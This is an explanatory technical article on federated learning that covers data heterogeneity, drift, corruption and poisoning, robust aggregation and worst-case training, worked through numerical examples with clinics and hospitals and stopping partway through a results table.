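# Distribution drift and data corruption in federated learning: what robust training can and cannot guarantee

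## How a model is trained on data that stay with their owners

Federated learning trains a single machine-learning model on data held by many separate parties, called clients, without collecting the data in one place. A coordinating computer, the server, sends out the current model, the clients train it on their own data, and the server combines the results into the next version. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) describes two main settings. In cross-device learning, the clients are phones, possibly millions of them, each with little data and many taking part only once. In cross-silo learning, the clients are organisations such as hospitals, numbering from two to a few hundred, and most of them take part in most rounds.

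Keeping data private also prevents anyone outside the client from checking them. Clients' data differ from place to place and change over time, and some are wrong or forged, but the server receives only lists of numbers from each client. A method that protects the model from forged numbers may also exclude a client whose data are merely unusual, and much of the theory of robust federated learning concerns this conflict.

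### Loss, gradient and update

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. In a phone keyboard that suggests the next word, the input is the text so far and the output is a probability for every word in the vocabulary. A loss measures how far the output is from the right answer, and averaging it over the examples of client i gives that client's loss, Lᵢ(θ). The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each parameter. Training repeatedly subtracts η times the gradient from θ, where η is a small number, and each step lowers the loss a little. The update a client sends back to the server is either a gradient or the difference between the model after local training and the model it received.

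A model with one parameter, θ, can show most of what can go wrong. Suppose ten clinics each hold a single number a, which is 1 at eight clinics and 5 at the other two. Each clinic's loss is ½(θ − a)². The slope is θ − a, so each training step at a clinic moves θ towards that clinic's number, and a clinic training alone would end with θ = a.

### One round of federated averaging

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard algorithm, federated averaging (FedAvg). A round goes as follows.

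1. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current θ.
2. Each of these clients runs gradient descent on its own data, in small batches, for a fixed number of passes.
3. Each returns the model it has arrived at.
4. The server takes the mean of the returned models, weighting each client by its number of examples. That mean is the θ of the next round.

If every client takes part and takes one step on all its data, the mean of their models is exactly the model that one step of gradient descent on the pooled data would produce. McMahan and colleagues let clients take many steps because communication was the bottleneck. They assumed upload speeds of 1 MB/s or less, while computing on the phone added little burden. They report needing 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than the one-step version. The extra steps also let local models move apart when the clients' data differ.

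Averaging the parameters of several neural networks can produce a bad network. McMahan and colleagues tested this by training two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. When the models started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either model alone. FedAvg starts every round from a shared model, so the researchers expect averaging to work. Their support for this is experimental, though, and both sets of images in this test came from the same distribution.

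If the ten clinics have equal weight and each takes one step from θ = 0 with η = ½, eight return 0.5 and two return 2.5, so the server's mean is 0.9. The next round gives 1.35, and every further round halves the remaining distance to 1.8, the average of the clinics' ten numbers. At 1.8 the slope is 0.8 at each of the eight clinics and −3.2 at each of the two. These slopes sum to zero, so training settles there even though no clinic holds that value.

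### What the server sees

In basic FedAvg, the server receives each client's model and example count, but not the examples themselves. A model or gradient can still reveal data. In the ten-clinic case, the gradient is θ − a and the server knows θ, so it can recover the clinic's number by subtraction. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives a more realistic example. Common networks for next-word prediction have, for each word, at least one parameter whose gradient entry is non-zero only if the user has typed that word, so anyone who sees one phone's gradient can tell which words were typed from its non-zero entries.

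To take a mean, however, the server needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of the example counts. Secure aggregation is a family of cryptographic protocols that give the server these sums without revealing any client's contribution. In Bonawitz and colleagues' version, each pair of clients agrees on a random mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the sum. All arithmetic wraps around at a fixed number. Suppose two clinics have updates of 1 and 5, the mask is 37 and the arithmetic wraps at 100. The first clinic sends 38, and the second sends 68, because 5 minus 37 is −32, which wraps to 68. Each message looks like a random number on its own, but together they add up to 106, which wraps to 6, the correct sum.

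If a phone drops out partway through a round, the pairwise masks it shares with other phones no longer cancel. The phones therefore split the secrets behind their masks into shares and distribute them among themselves, so that enough of the remaining phones can together rebuild a missing phone's masks. However, a server could falsely declare a phone missing, collect the shares and remove the masks from an update that had arrived. Bonawitz and colleagues prevent this by adding a second mask to every update. For any one phone, the others release shares of either the pairwise masks or the second mask, never both. The protocol tolerates the loss of up to a third of the phones. With 1,024 phones and about a million parameters, each phone sends 1.73 times as much data as it would without this protection.

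Secure aggregation makes errors harder to detect. If the server could read the ten clinics' numbers, it would at least notice that two stand apart. Under secure aggregation it receives only the total, 18, which could also come from ten clinics that all hold 1.8, or from nine that hold 1 and one that holds 9. The masking also does not test whether an input is true. Bonawitz and colleagues assume that users follow the protocol, and the masks cancel whether the numbers are true or false.

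Rules that limit outliers, such as a median, work by comparing individual updates. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) calls their compatibility with existing secure aggregation unclear, because those protocols were designed mainly to compute sums. At least one such rule is compatible. In *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019) approximate a kind of median through repeated secure averages, using about three times the communication of FedAvg. Their method requires even clients with corrupted updates to carry out the aggregation step faithfully, and they state that no scheme built from secure averages can be robust without this.

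### On phones and in hospitals

Google has trained models for its Android keyboard, Gboard, this way for years. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for a Japanese language model. Under the older system, 6,500 phones per round computed gradients and sent them under secure aggregation, for 3,000 rounds over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 8.5 million contributed, 20.5 million never received any work, and 6.5 million received work but never finished it. Phones that were available often, or when few others were, were more likely to be selected, so the model averaged over those phones rather than over all users.

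The newer system departs from the original idea by having phones upload the training examples themselves, in encrypted form, to trusted execution environments, processors that shield their memory from the machine's operator. Training happens in these environments, and the decryption keys go only to programs that Google has published beforehand. In about six days the system gathered 17.8 million uploads and used all of them. Although the data leave the phone, Daly and colleagues still call this federated learning because they define it by the client's control over the data instead of by where the computing takes place. They acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known security limits. The engineers who run the training still cannot read the examples, so the problem of bad data has changed less than one might expect.

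In *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer*, Tölle, Garthe and colleagues (2025) connected eight German university hospitals that held 8,104 heart CT scans. They trained each model for 20 rounds of a FedAvg variant, with ten local passes per round. They encrypted the connections but left secure aggregation and similar methods to later work, and they assumed that every hospital was honest. That assumption is reasonable because the partners knew one another, but it gives no protection against mistakes. The researchers could not inspect the scans centrally, but they could exchange the annotations, which were coordinates that doctors had marked on the scans. When they overlaid the annotations, they found that someone had swapped the labels of the upper and lower points of the membranous septum, a thin wall inside the heart.

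In a separate comparison, annotators from the different hospitals marked scans from a public collection. Some placed the same landmark in systematically different positions, although all had the same written instructions. The project therefore contained both a clear error and an honest difference in habit. To tell them apart, the researchers needed to know what a heart looks like and to see the labels, which a server in ordinary FedAvg never receives.

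Plain FedAvg is also in use. *Nationwide federated learning for histopathology* (Babendererde, Lemke and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a model that outlines tumour tissue on microscope slides. University hospitals in Cologne, Essen and Leipzig took part in every round. They trained on public datasets placed at the hospitals, not on patients' records, so the study tested the network more than it tested the use of clinical data. On colorectal slides, the model's average score for overlap with the experts' outlines was 0.754 out of 1. The score was 0.822 in Cologne, 0.748 in Essen and 0.691 in Leipzig, where the slides came from a different city's pathology institute. The average alone would hide this gap, though the gap proves little with only one or two test cases per hospital.

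### What training should minimise

With n clients, all of them honest, the usual goal is the θ that makes the average loss smallest:

F(θ) = (1/n) · [L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + Lₙ(θ)]

FedAvg, as McMahan and colleagues defined it, weights each client's loss by its share of the examples. In the German heart study, one of the eight hospitals had 3,001 scans and another had 20. Weighting by number of scans would give the larger hospital 37 per cent of the average and the smaller about a quarter of one per cent, while weighting clients equally would give each an eighth. Much of the theory on corrupted clients uses equal weights, as does the clinic example.

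Now let f of the n clients be corrupted, so that what they send does not reflect what they were meant to report. Pillutla and colleagues allow for faulty sensors and hardware bugs as well as for attackers, and in their model the server does not know which devices are affected. Including such clients in the goal makes little sense, because a client that may report anything can move the average anywhere. *Robust Distributed Learning*, in the form that *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) gives the problem, replaces F with the average loss of the honest clients alone. Write H for the set of honest clients, of which there are n − f:

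F_H(θ) = (1/(n − f)) · Σ Lᵢ(θ), summed over the clients i in H

The server can compute F from what clients report, but it cannot compute F_H, because H is unknown. Even if exactly two of the ten clinics were known to be corrupted, there would be 45 possible pairs. The best θ is 1 if both clinics that hold 5 are left out, 1.5 if one of them and one of the others are left out, and 2 if two clinics that hold 1 are left out.

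Usually the server does not know f either. The two clinics with 5 may serve a region where the true value is 5. Then all ten clinics are honest, F_H equals F, and plain averaging's 1.8 is the right answer to the question as posed, though it suits neither group well. Or the two clinics may share a faulty instrument. Then the right answer is 1, and plain averaging is off by 0.8. The clinics send the same updates in both cases. If someone mistakes the regional difference for a fault and the model settles at 1, its error is 4 at each of the two clinics in that region.

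## What it means for data to differ, drift or be corrupted

The two clinics that hold 5 may be honest or faulty, and a statistician would describe their data the same way in either case, by a probability distribution. Write x for an input to the model, such as a heart scan, and y for its label, such as a diagnosis. Client i draws its examples from a distribution Pᵢ(x, y), which splits into factors in two ways:

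Pᵢ(x, y) = Pᵢ(x) · Pᵢ(y | x) = Pᵢ(y) · Pᵢ(x | y)

Pᵢ(x) is how often each input x occurs at client i, and Pᵢ(y) is how often each label y occurs there. Pᵢ(y | x) is the probability of label y given input x.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Covariate shift is a difference in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) gives the example of people who write the same words with different slants and stroke widths. Label shift is a difference in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, kangaroos are common in Australia and rare elsewhere, but they look alike everywhere. Concept shift is a difference in P(y | x), so the same input has different right answers at different clients. For instance, two people may disagree on whether a sentence sounds positive.

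Under covariate shift, the same function from x to y is right for every client, so training a single shared model makes sense in principle. But when clients differ by concept shift, no single function is right for all of them, and *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* concludes that they may need their own models.

Label shift can cause the same trouble. Suppose a test comes out positive for 90 per cent of people with a disease and 10 per cent of people without it, at every clinic. Where 1 per cent of patients have the disease, a positive result means an 8 per cent chance of having it. Where 20 per cent have it, the same result means a 69 per cent chance. The two clinics have the same P(x | y) but different P(y | x), so a model that sees only the test result must be wrong at one of them. The categories therefore overlap. *Non-IID data in Federated Learning* (2024), another survey,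 notes that if two clients have the same P(x), a difference in P(y) implies one in P(y | x).

Researchers do not agree on names for the ways data can differ. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026) uses "covariate shift" for differences in either P(x) or P(y). *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* uses "concept drift" for differences between clients in P(x | y), even if nothing changes over time.

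Most experiments create these differences artificially by splitting a public dataset. To produce label shift, researchers often draw random class proportions for each client from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter sets how uneven they are, or give each client a single class. *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics* (2026) covers more kinds of shift. Its experiments rotate images by different angles to produce covariate shift. For concept shift, some clients classify digits as odd or even, while others classify them by whether they are below 5. Real datasets probably mix several kinds of shift at once, so a method that works on one artificial split may not work on them.

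### Change over time

Heterogeneity is a difference between clients' data in the same round, while drift is a change in one client's data between rounds. Li, Fenoglio and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Federated Learning with Profile Mapping under Distribution Shifts and Drifts*, but call the difference between clients "distribution shift". The two can occur together but call for different responses, because a model that suits all clients today may suit none of them next year.

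Drift can be abrupt or gradual. In *Shift Happens*, Bhope, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2025) give sensor recalibration as a cause of abrupt change, and sensor wear and changing seasons as causes of gradual change. If one of the eight clinics that hold 1 moves to 5 in a single round, the training target, which is the average of all ten numbers, rises from 1.8 to 2.2 in that round. If the clinic's number instead rises by 0.1 per round, the target takes 40 rounds to rise as far, and the change of 0.01 in each round is easy to mistake for noise. Clients also change at different times, and Bhope and colleagues point out that averaging can then spread the effect of one client's change to clients whose data have stayed the same.

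The data that reach the server can change even if no client's data do. Phones usually train at night, when they are charging and on free wi-fi, so the phones available at any hour come mostly from particular longitudes. Some phones that will use the model may also lack the memory to train it. Clients that never took part in training may use the finished model too, which *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) calls "out-client shift". All of these are distribution shifts, because the model is used on data unlike its training data, but none requires any client's data to drift.

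### Client drift

Client drift comes from the training procedure and occurs even when all data stay fixed. For example, suppose client A has loss ½θ², which is smallest at 0, and client B has loss 2(θ − 5)², which is smallest at 5. B's loss is steeper, so the average of the two losses is smallest at 4. If A and B take one step each per round, plain averaging settles at 4. With two steps per round and step size η = 0.1, it settles at about 3.86. If each client reaches the minimum of its own loss before the server averages their models, the result is 2.5.

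Karimireddy, Kale and colleagues (2019) proved in *SCAFFOLD* that client drift slows FedAvg even when every client takes part and uses all its data at each step. Smaller steps reduce the error (η = 0.01 gives 3.99 in the example) but slow training. Their algorithm, SCAFFOLD, instead corrects each local step by an estimate of how the client's direction differs from the average. According to *Scaffold with Stochastic Gradients* (2025), the ideal correction cancels the client's own gradient at the shared optimum. At θ = 4 the gradients of A and B are 4 and −4, so with this correction neither client moves away from 4. The ten clinics do not have this problem because their losses are all equally steep.

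### Kinds of corruption

Corruption ranges from stray errors to deliberate forgery. The main question for a defence is how far a corrupted client can move its own update.

| Kind of corruption | What can be wrong | Limit on the effect on one update |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Inputs or labels, with unrelated errors | Depends on the size of the errors, some of which cancel |
| Systematic fault | Inputs or labels, with the same error repeated | Depends on the size of the error, which does not cancel |
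| Label poisoning | Any labels, chosen on purpose | Exists for some losses and not for others |
| General data poisoning | Any inputs and labels, chosen on purpose | Only what the client's software enforces |
| Byzantine messages | The update itself | None |

The table's order is rough, because a faulty scanner alters inputs and someone who can only change labels cannot. But general data poisoning can reproduce everything above it in the table, and a Byzantine client can reproduce everything in the table.

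If a clinic's measurement errors average to zero, the error in its mean shrinks as it measures more patients. A scanner that adds 4 to every reading raises the mean by 4 however many patients the clinic scans. Random label errors do not cancel completely either. Suppose 90 per cent of patients with a certain scan have a disease, and a clerk flips one label in five at random. The records will show the disease in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of these patients. A model trained on these records will still predict the disease, but with less confidence.

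Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, define label poisoning as a change to any fraction of a client's labels while the client otherwise follows the protocol. They assume that a poisoned client's gradient lies within some distance A of the honest average, and prove this for softmax regression, a simple classifier that computes a probability for each of K classes. The distance is bounded there because changing the label of an example with input x moves that example's gradient by only √2 times the length of x. The gradient's part for class k is (pₖ − 1)x if k is the label and pₖx if it is not, where pₖ is the model's probability for that class. Changing the label therefore adds x to one class's part and subtracts x from another's, whatever the model's parameters θ are. For inputs without negative entries, such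 as pixel values, Peng and colleagues show that A is at most 2√K times the length of the largest average input at any client. They have no such proof for neural networks, but the distances they measured while training some on images stayed moderate, which supports the assumption without proving it.

However, the limit comes from the loss, not from the fact that only labels change. In the clinic example, the number a is the label and the gradient is θ − a, so a clinic that reports 1,000 instead of 1 moves its gradient by 999.

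A bounded effect can still do serious damage. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025), carefully chosen label flips reduced accuracy almost as much as a known attack that forges gradients, in the settings tested. Random flips consistently did less harm. An attacker can also adapt the labels to the model as it trains. In one of the attacks that Peng and colleagues simulated, the poisoned client gives each example the label to which the current model assigns the lowest probability.

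Someone who can change inputs as well can usually move the gradient further. In softmax regression at θ = 0, multiplying every pixel by 100 makes the gradient 100 times as long. The client's software could prevent this by clipping pixels to their normal range, because under data poisoning the client still runs its software correctly. A Byzantine client can skip both the clipping and the gradient computation. If the other nine clinics send numbers that add up to 13, a Byzantine clinic that knows this can send 987 and make the mean 100. A software bug can also produce arbitrary messages, so Byzantine behaviour need not be malicious.

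*On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) also distinguishes between clients whose data can all be poisoned and clients where only some examples can be. The unavoidable error from wholly poisoned clients grows with the differences between honest clients, while the error from partly poisoned clients grows with the variation within each client's own data. When clients differ a great deal, an attacker therefore does more harm by controlling all the data at a tenth of the clients than a tenth of the data at every client.

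### Is the Byzantine model too pessimistic?

Critics of the Byzantine model object that real clients rarely behave arbitrarily, and that none knows what all the others are sending. Data poisoning seems a more realistic threat, and *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as easier to carry out and harder to detect. It also seems weaker, because a Byzantine client can imitate any data poisoner by training on the poisoned data.

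Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, show that poisoned data can also imitate forged gradients. For an attack whose forged gradients converge over time, they construct a dataset that does equal harm. The attacker decides which model to report, generates random inputs and labels them with that model. Honest training on this dataset then produces nearly the model the attacker wanted. The proof requires convex losses, for which every local minimum is global, and a personalised system in which every client that supplies enough data obtains a model that fits its data. It does not cover a single neural network shared by all clients.

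The 2024 paper reaches a similar conclusion for a single shared model and a class of well-behaved losses. Under data poisoning, no method can avoid a certain level of error, and a robust method can keep the error caused by Byzantine clients to about that level. Protecting against Byzantine clients, the stronger threat, therefore adds little error. Both results assume that the attacker can choose inputs freely. Peng and colleagues prove that plain averaging can do better than the robust rules when poisoning affects only labels, the limit A holds, and the data are sufficiently heterogeneous.

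### Cases where the definitions meet

A hospital that codes a diagnosis differently from the others produces concept shift. In one experiment in *Client-Conditional Federated Learning via Local Training Data Statistics*, each group of clients has its own random permutation of the ten class labels, and the method has to treat them all as legitimate differences. Peng and colleagues have a poisoned client replace each digit label b with 9 − b, which is also a permutation of ten labels, but they treat it as an attack. If the two permutations were the same, the two studies would contain identical data. Whether the relabeling is an attack depends on the model's purpose. A model that takes account of which client it serves can learn every coding, but reversed labels don't help train a single model meant to predict the usual ones.

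A miscalibrated scanner is hard to classify. If it adds 4 to every reading, P(x) changes. If doctors elsewhere diagnose a disease at readings above 6, the same patients have readings above 10 on this scanner, so P(y | x) changes as well. The readings are wrong as measurements, but they are the right training data if the hospital keeps the scanner and wants the model to interpret its output. If a technician will recalibrate the scanner next month, training on these readings prepares the model for data it will no longer receive, and the repair will appear as an abrupt shift. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) treats differences in features as diversity that helps a model generalise.

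A region with a rare disease shows label shift. Its records are accurate and its client is honest, but its updates may lie far from the others because no other client's data train the model to recognise that disease. There may be good reason to leave the region out if the model will serve only other regions, but its data are not corrupted.

The careless clerk's mistakes, by contrast, are wrong whichever population the model serves. But they are hard to recognise, because a hospital where the same scan is a weaker sign of the disease could have accurate records that also show the disease in 74 per cent of cases.

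A poisoner who imitates an unusual region removes even that difference. If the forged examples follow the distribution such a region would have, no statistic of the data or the updates can distinguish the poisoner from an honest client. Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) observe that a poisoner can show its entire dataset and prove that it trained correctly. On questions without a clear ground truth, such as which posts a platform should remove, it can always claim that the data reflect a sincere view. They add that discarding such a client as an outlier may mean ignoring a minority, which they consider unethical.

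Calling data corrupted therefore requires knowing what the client should have reported and whom the model will serve, which the data alone cannot show. The engineers who run the training can sometimes find this out by visiting a hospital or testing an instrument. Without this knowledge, some definitions do not distinguish deliberate changes from accidental ones. Li and colleagues, for example, list adversarial activity alongside user behaviour and environment as causes of distribution shift.

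### Measuring how much honest clients differ

Proofs about robust training need a number for how much honest clients disagree, because without some limit on it no method can guarantee a useful result. The usual measure compares gradients instead of distributions. Let H again be the set of honest clients, n − f in number, and F_H their average loss. The clients satisfy G-gradient dissimilarity if, for every θ,

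(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇F_H(θ)‖² ≤ G², summed over the clients i in H

Here ∇ is the gradient and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. The left side is the spread of the honest gradients, meaning their average squared distance from their mean. If all ten clinics are honest, eight gradients lie 0.8 from the mean and two lie 3.2 from it. The spread is then (8 × 0.64 + 2 × 10.24)/10 = 2.56 at every θ, so G = 1.6.

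A constant limit works here only because the clinics' losses are equally steep. *Robust Distributed Learning* gives an example where it fails. Two honest clients fit a line through the origin by least squares, with loss ½(θx − y)². One holds the single point x = 1, y = 0, so its gradient is θ. The other holds x = 0, y = 1. Its prediction is 0 whatever θ is, so its gradient is 0. The mean gradient is θ/2, and each client's gradient differs from it by θ/2, so the spread is θ²/4. The spread is 25 at θ = 10 and 2,500 at θ = 100. No constant G² bounds the spread for every θ, even in a problem as basic as least squares.

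(G, B)-gradient dissimilarity allows the spread to grow with the slope of the average loss:

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇F_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇F_H(θ)‖²

In the two-client example, the squared length of the mean gradient is also θ²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1. Setting B = 0 recovers the constant limit.

At the best shared model θ*, the average gradient is zero and the B term disappears, so G² must be at least the spread that remains there. B describes how quickly the spread may grow away from θ*. *Robust Distributed Learning* proves that suitable values exist whenever each client's loss is convex, its gradient changes at a bounded rate, and the average loss rises fast enough away from its minimum. If L_max is the largest of the clients' rates and μ measures how fast the average loss rises, one can take B² = 2L_max/μ − 1 and G² equal to twice the spread at θ*. In the two-client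 case, L_max is 1 and μ is ½, so the formula gives B² = 3, although B² = 1 is enough.

The same letters can stand for different quantities in different papers. Karimireddy and colleagues limit the average squared length of the gradients rather than their distance from the mean, so their B² equals 1 + B² in the notation used here. Peng and colleagues use the largest distance of any honest gradient from the mean, which is 3.2 for the ten clinics instead of 1.6.

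All these measures cover honest clients only, so their values depend on which clients are honest. If the two clinics that hold 5 have faulty instruments, the remaining eight agree exactly, and G is 0 instead of 1.6. The server cannot determine which value applies.

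## Honest but different data: plain averaging and worst-case training

If every client is honest, the server has no reason to leave out any update, but plain averaging can still go wrong in two ways. Client drift can take the model to a point that does not minimise the average loss F. Even a model that exactly minimises F can perform badly for some clients, because the average loss can be low while a few clients have a high loss. The two problems call for different methods, though experiments often mix their effects.

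### Correcting client drift

Client A has the loss ½θ² and client B has the loss 2(θ − 1)², which is the earlier two-client example with B's minimum moved from 5 to 1. The gradients, θ and 4(θ − 1), now cancel at the joint optimum, θ = 0.8. If each client trains to convergence before the server averages the models, the result is θ = 0.5, the mean of the two minima, which does not depend on how steep each loss is. Further rounds do not help, because each client returns the same model wherever it starts. B's loss is 0.5 at θ = 0.5, compared with 0.08 at the joint optimum.

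FedProx discourages clients from moving far by adding a penalty to each client's loss, (ρ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖², where θ is the model the server sent, θ′ is the client's local model and ρ sets the strength. In the example, A now returns ρθ/(1 + ρ) and B returns (4 + ρθ)/(4 + ρ). Training settles where the mean of these equals θ, at θ = 4(1 + ρ)/(8 + 5ρ). That gives 0.62 for ρ = 1, 0.76 for ρ = 10 and 0.795 for ρ = 100, so no finite ρ reaches 0.8. A strong penalty also slows training. Each round covers 65 per cent of the remaining distance when ρ = 1, but only 2.4 per cent when ρ = 100. In *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Client Drift Minimization*, Krouka, Ben Issaid and Bennis (2025) make the same two criticisms in general terms, saying that FedProx does not fully align the clients' optima with the shared one and that it needs careful tuning.

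SCAFFOLD corrects the direction of each step instead of limiting its length. In its simplest version, each client computes its gradient cᵢ at the server's model, and the server averages these into c. During local training, client i then follows its current gradient minus cᵢ plus c. Starting from θ = 0.5, A's gradient is 0.5 and B's is −2, which average to −0.75. A's corrected gradient is θ − 1.25 and B's is 4θ − 2.75, so clients that train to convergence return 1.25 and 0.69. The mean is 0.97, and the next rounds give 0.71, 0.85 and 0.77, approaching 0.8, where the correction keeps both clients in place. The method requires clients and server to exchange a second list of numbers as long as the model.

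Both methods are designed to reach the minimum of F, where A's loss is four times B's, so neither changes which clients the model fits best. This is clearer in the ten-clinic example, which has no client drift to correct. FedAvg, FedProx and SCAFFOLD all settle at 1.8 there, with a loss of 0.32 at each of the eight clinics that hold 1 and 5.12 at each of the two that hold 5.

### Minimising the largest loss

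In *Agnostic Federated Learning*, Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) question the choice of F itself. The clients' shares of the training data depend on accidents, such as which phones were charging and online, and may not match the population that will use the model. Agnostic federated learning (AFL) therefore treats the mix as unknown and prepares for the worst one:

minimise over θ the maximum over λ of λ₁L₁(θ) + λ₂L₂(θ) + … + λₙLₙ(θ)

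The weights λᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. With no other constraint, the weighted loss is highest when all the weight is on the client with the largest loss, so AFL minimises the largest loss. The uncertainty set then contains every mixture of the clients' distributions. An engineer who knows more about the future users can restrict the weights to a smaller set.

For the ten clinics, worst-case training gives 3, halfway between 1 and 5. Every clinic then has a loss of 2. That is down from 5.12 under plain averaging for the two clinics that hold 5, and up from 0.32 for the other eight. The average loss rises from 1.28 to 2, as it must, because 1.8 was by definition the point with the lowest average loss.

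AFL finds this point by alternating two updates. One moves the model downhill on the weighted loss, and the other moves weight towards the clients with high losses:

θ ← θ − η · (λ₁∇L₁(θ) + … + λₙ∇Lₙ(θ))

λ ← the permitted weights closest to λ + γ · (L₁(θ), …, Lₙ(θ))

Here γ is the step size for the weights, and both updates use the values from before the step. We can follow them by hand if we treat the clinics as two groups and start from plain averaging, where θ = 1.8 and the group that holds 5 has a weight of 0.2. With η = ½ and γ = 0.05, the first step raises that weight to 0.32 but leaves θ at 1.8, because the gradients still balance under the old weights. The second step brings the weight to 0.44 and θ to 2.04. By the fifth, the weight is 0.62 and θ is 3.08. Both have passed their final values of 0.5 and 3, and they settle there after shrinking swings. The final model is a weighted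 average in which two clinics count as much as the other eight together.

Mohri and colleagues prove that, for convex losses with bounded gradients, the average of the θs from all T steps has a worst-case loss within order 1/√T of the best achievable. They average the θs because θ may still be oscillating at the last step.

That result concerns the losses measured on the training examples. A second theorem extends it to new examples from the same clients. With high probability, and for every permitted mixture at once, the true loss exceeds the measured loss by no more than a margin. Part of the margin reflects how flexible the model is, and part grows with √(s/m), where m is the total number of examples, mₖ is the number at client k, and

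s = m · (λ₁²/m₁ + … + λₙ²/mₙ)

If the weights equal the clients' shares of the data, s is 1 and the margin is the usual one for m examples. If all the weight falls on client k, s/m becomes 1/mₖ, as if client k's examples were the only ones. In the German heart study, putting all the weight on the smallest hospital would give the margin of a study with only 20 scans.

### What the worst-off group gains and the others lose

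Mohri and colleagues tested AFL on census records, using a simple classifier that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. They split the records into 413 people with doctorates and 32,148 without. Training on the pooled data gave 69.6 per cent accuracy on the doctorate group and 82.1 per cent overall. AFL raised accuracy on the doctorate group to 71.5 per cent and lowered overall accuracy to 80.1 per cent. A model trained only on the doctorate group reached 73.6 per cent on that group but only 53.1 per cent on everyone else.

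A language model trained on film dialogue and newspaper-style documents showed the same trade-off. Perplexity is roughly the number of words the model is choosing among at each step. AFL lowered it from 97 to 86 on documents, the harder group, but raised it from 63 to 78 on dialogue. In a third test, on photographs of clothing, both the worst group and the average improved, but the worst group's gain of 3.3 points was smaller than the reported plus-or-minus margins of 6 to 8 points on its scores. These are small models from 2019, so the scores are of historical interest, but two of the three tests show the trade-off expected from the clinic example.

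A client's loss can be high because its data are hard to predict, and not only because training neglected that client. In an example that Mohri and colleagues use for another purpose, the right answer is always yes in one group, and yes or no with equal probability in the other. The model's inputs don't distinguish the groups, so it has to predict the same probability of yes for everyone.

Plain averaging yields ¾. Under the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, the predictable group's loss is 0.29 and the random group's is 0.84. AFL yields ½, and both losses become 0.69. The researchers correctly conclude that averaging can do worse than AFL on the worst mixture even with unlimited data. But no model can bring the random group's loss below 0.69. Relative to the lowest loss possible for each group, averaging leaves an excess of 0.29 for the predictable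 group and 0.14 for the random group. AFL removes the random group's excess but raises the predictable group's to 0.69, so the group with perfectly regular data receives the prediction of a coin toss. AFL would likewise shift weight to a corrupted client whose labels follow no pattern.

Mohri and colleagues say that AFL can reduce bias from the training procedure but not bias in the training data. If past employers underpaid women, a salary model with equal losses for both sexes would still learn to predict lower salaries for women.

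### Worst-case training with fewer messages

AFL's analysis assumes that the server hears from clients at every step, which gives up the main saving of FedAvg. Distributionally robust federated averaging (DRFA), a later method, restores the local steps. As Krouka and colleagues describe the scheme, a round works like this:

1. The server draws clients at random with probabilities given by λ, so that clients with high weights train more often. It also picks one of the τ local steps at random.
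2. Each chosen client takes τ steps and returns two models, its final one and the one it had at the picked step.
3. The server averages the final models into the next θ, and the others into a snapshot.
4. The server sends the snapshot to a fresh sample of clients, drawn with equal probability. They report their losses on it, and the server uses these to update λ.

The snapshot saves communication. An exact update of λ would need the clients' losses after every local step. The loss at one randomly picked step, multiplied by τ, on average equals the sum over all the steps, so a single report is enough. However, the server needs each client's loss separately, and secure aggregation would hide these losses because it reveals only sums.

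Because DRFA clients take many local steps, client drift returns. Krouka and colleagues combine DRFA's handling of λ with a correction from an earlier method called FedDyn, and name the result DRDM. Each client minimises

Lᵢ(θ′) − gᵢ · θ′ + (ρ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖²

where gᵢ is its gradient as recorded at the end of its last round. The final term is the FedProx penalty. The middle term does the work of SCAFFOLD's correction, because at a shared optimum it cancels the client's own gradient. For A and B at θ = 0.8, g is 0.8 and −0.8, and both clients stay where they are for any ρ. FedProx lacks this term, which is why it came to rest short of 0.8.

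For convex losses, Krouka and colleagues prove that DRDM's distance from the worst-case solution shrinks as 1/T^(3/8), where T is the number of local steps. This is slower than AFL's 1/√T, but DRDM needs only about T^(3/4) rounds of communication. Measured in rounds, R, both rates are 1/√R. The proof therefore does not show that the extra local steps speed up training by more than a constant factor, and the support for using them comes from experiments.

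Those experiments simulated 30 clients, with 20 taking part in each round and running ten local steps. The table gives the results for a small neural network that learns to classify handwritten Japanese characters into ten classes. In both settings, most of a client's images come from a few classes. In the second, the largest client also holds about eleven times as much data as the smallest. SCAFF-PD is a 2023 method that combines worst-case training with a correction like SCAFFOLD's.

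| Method | Loss it minimises | Corrects client drift | Equal amounts of data: average / worst client (% accuracy) | Unequal amounts: average / worst client (% accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | Average | No | 84.1 / 68.4 | 78.9 / 58.0 |
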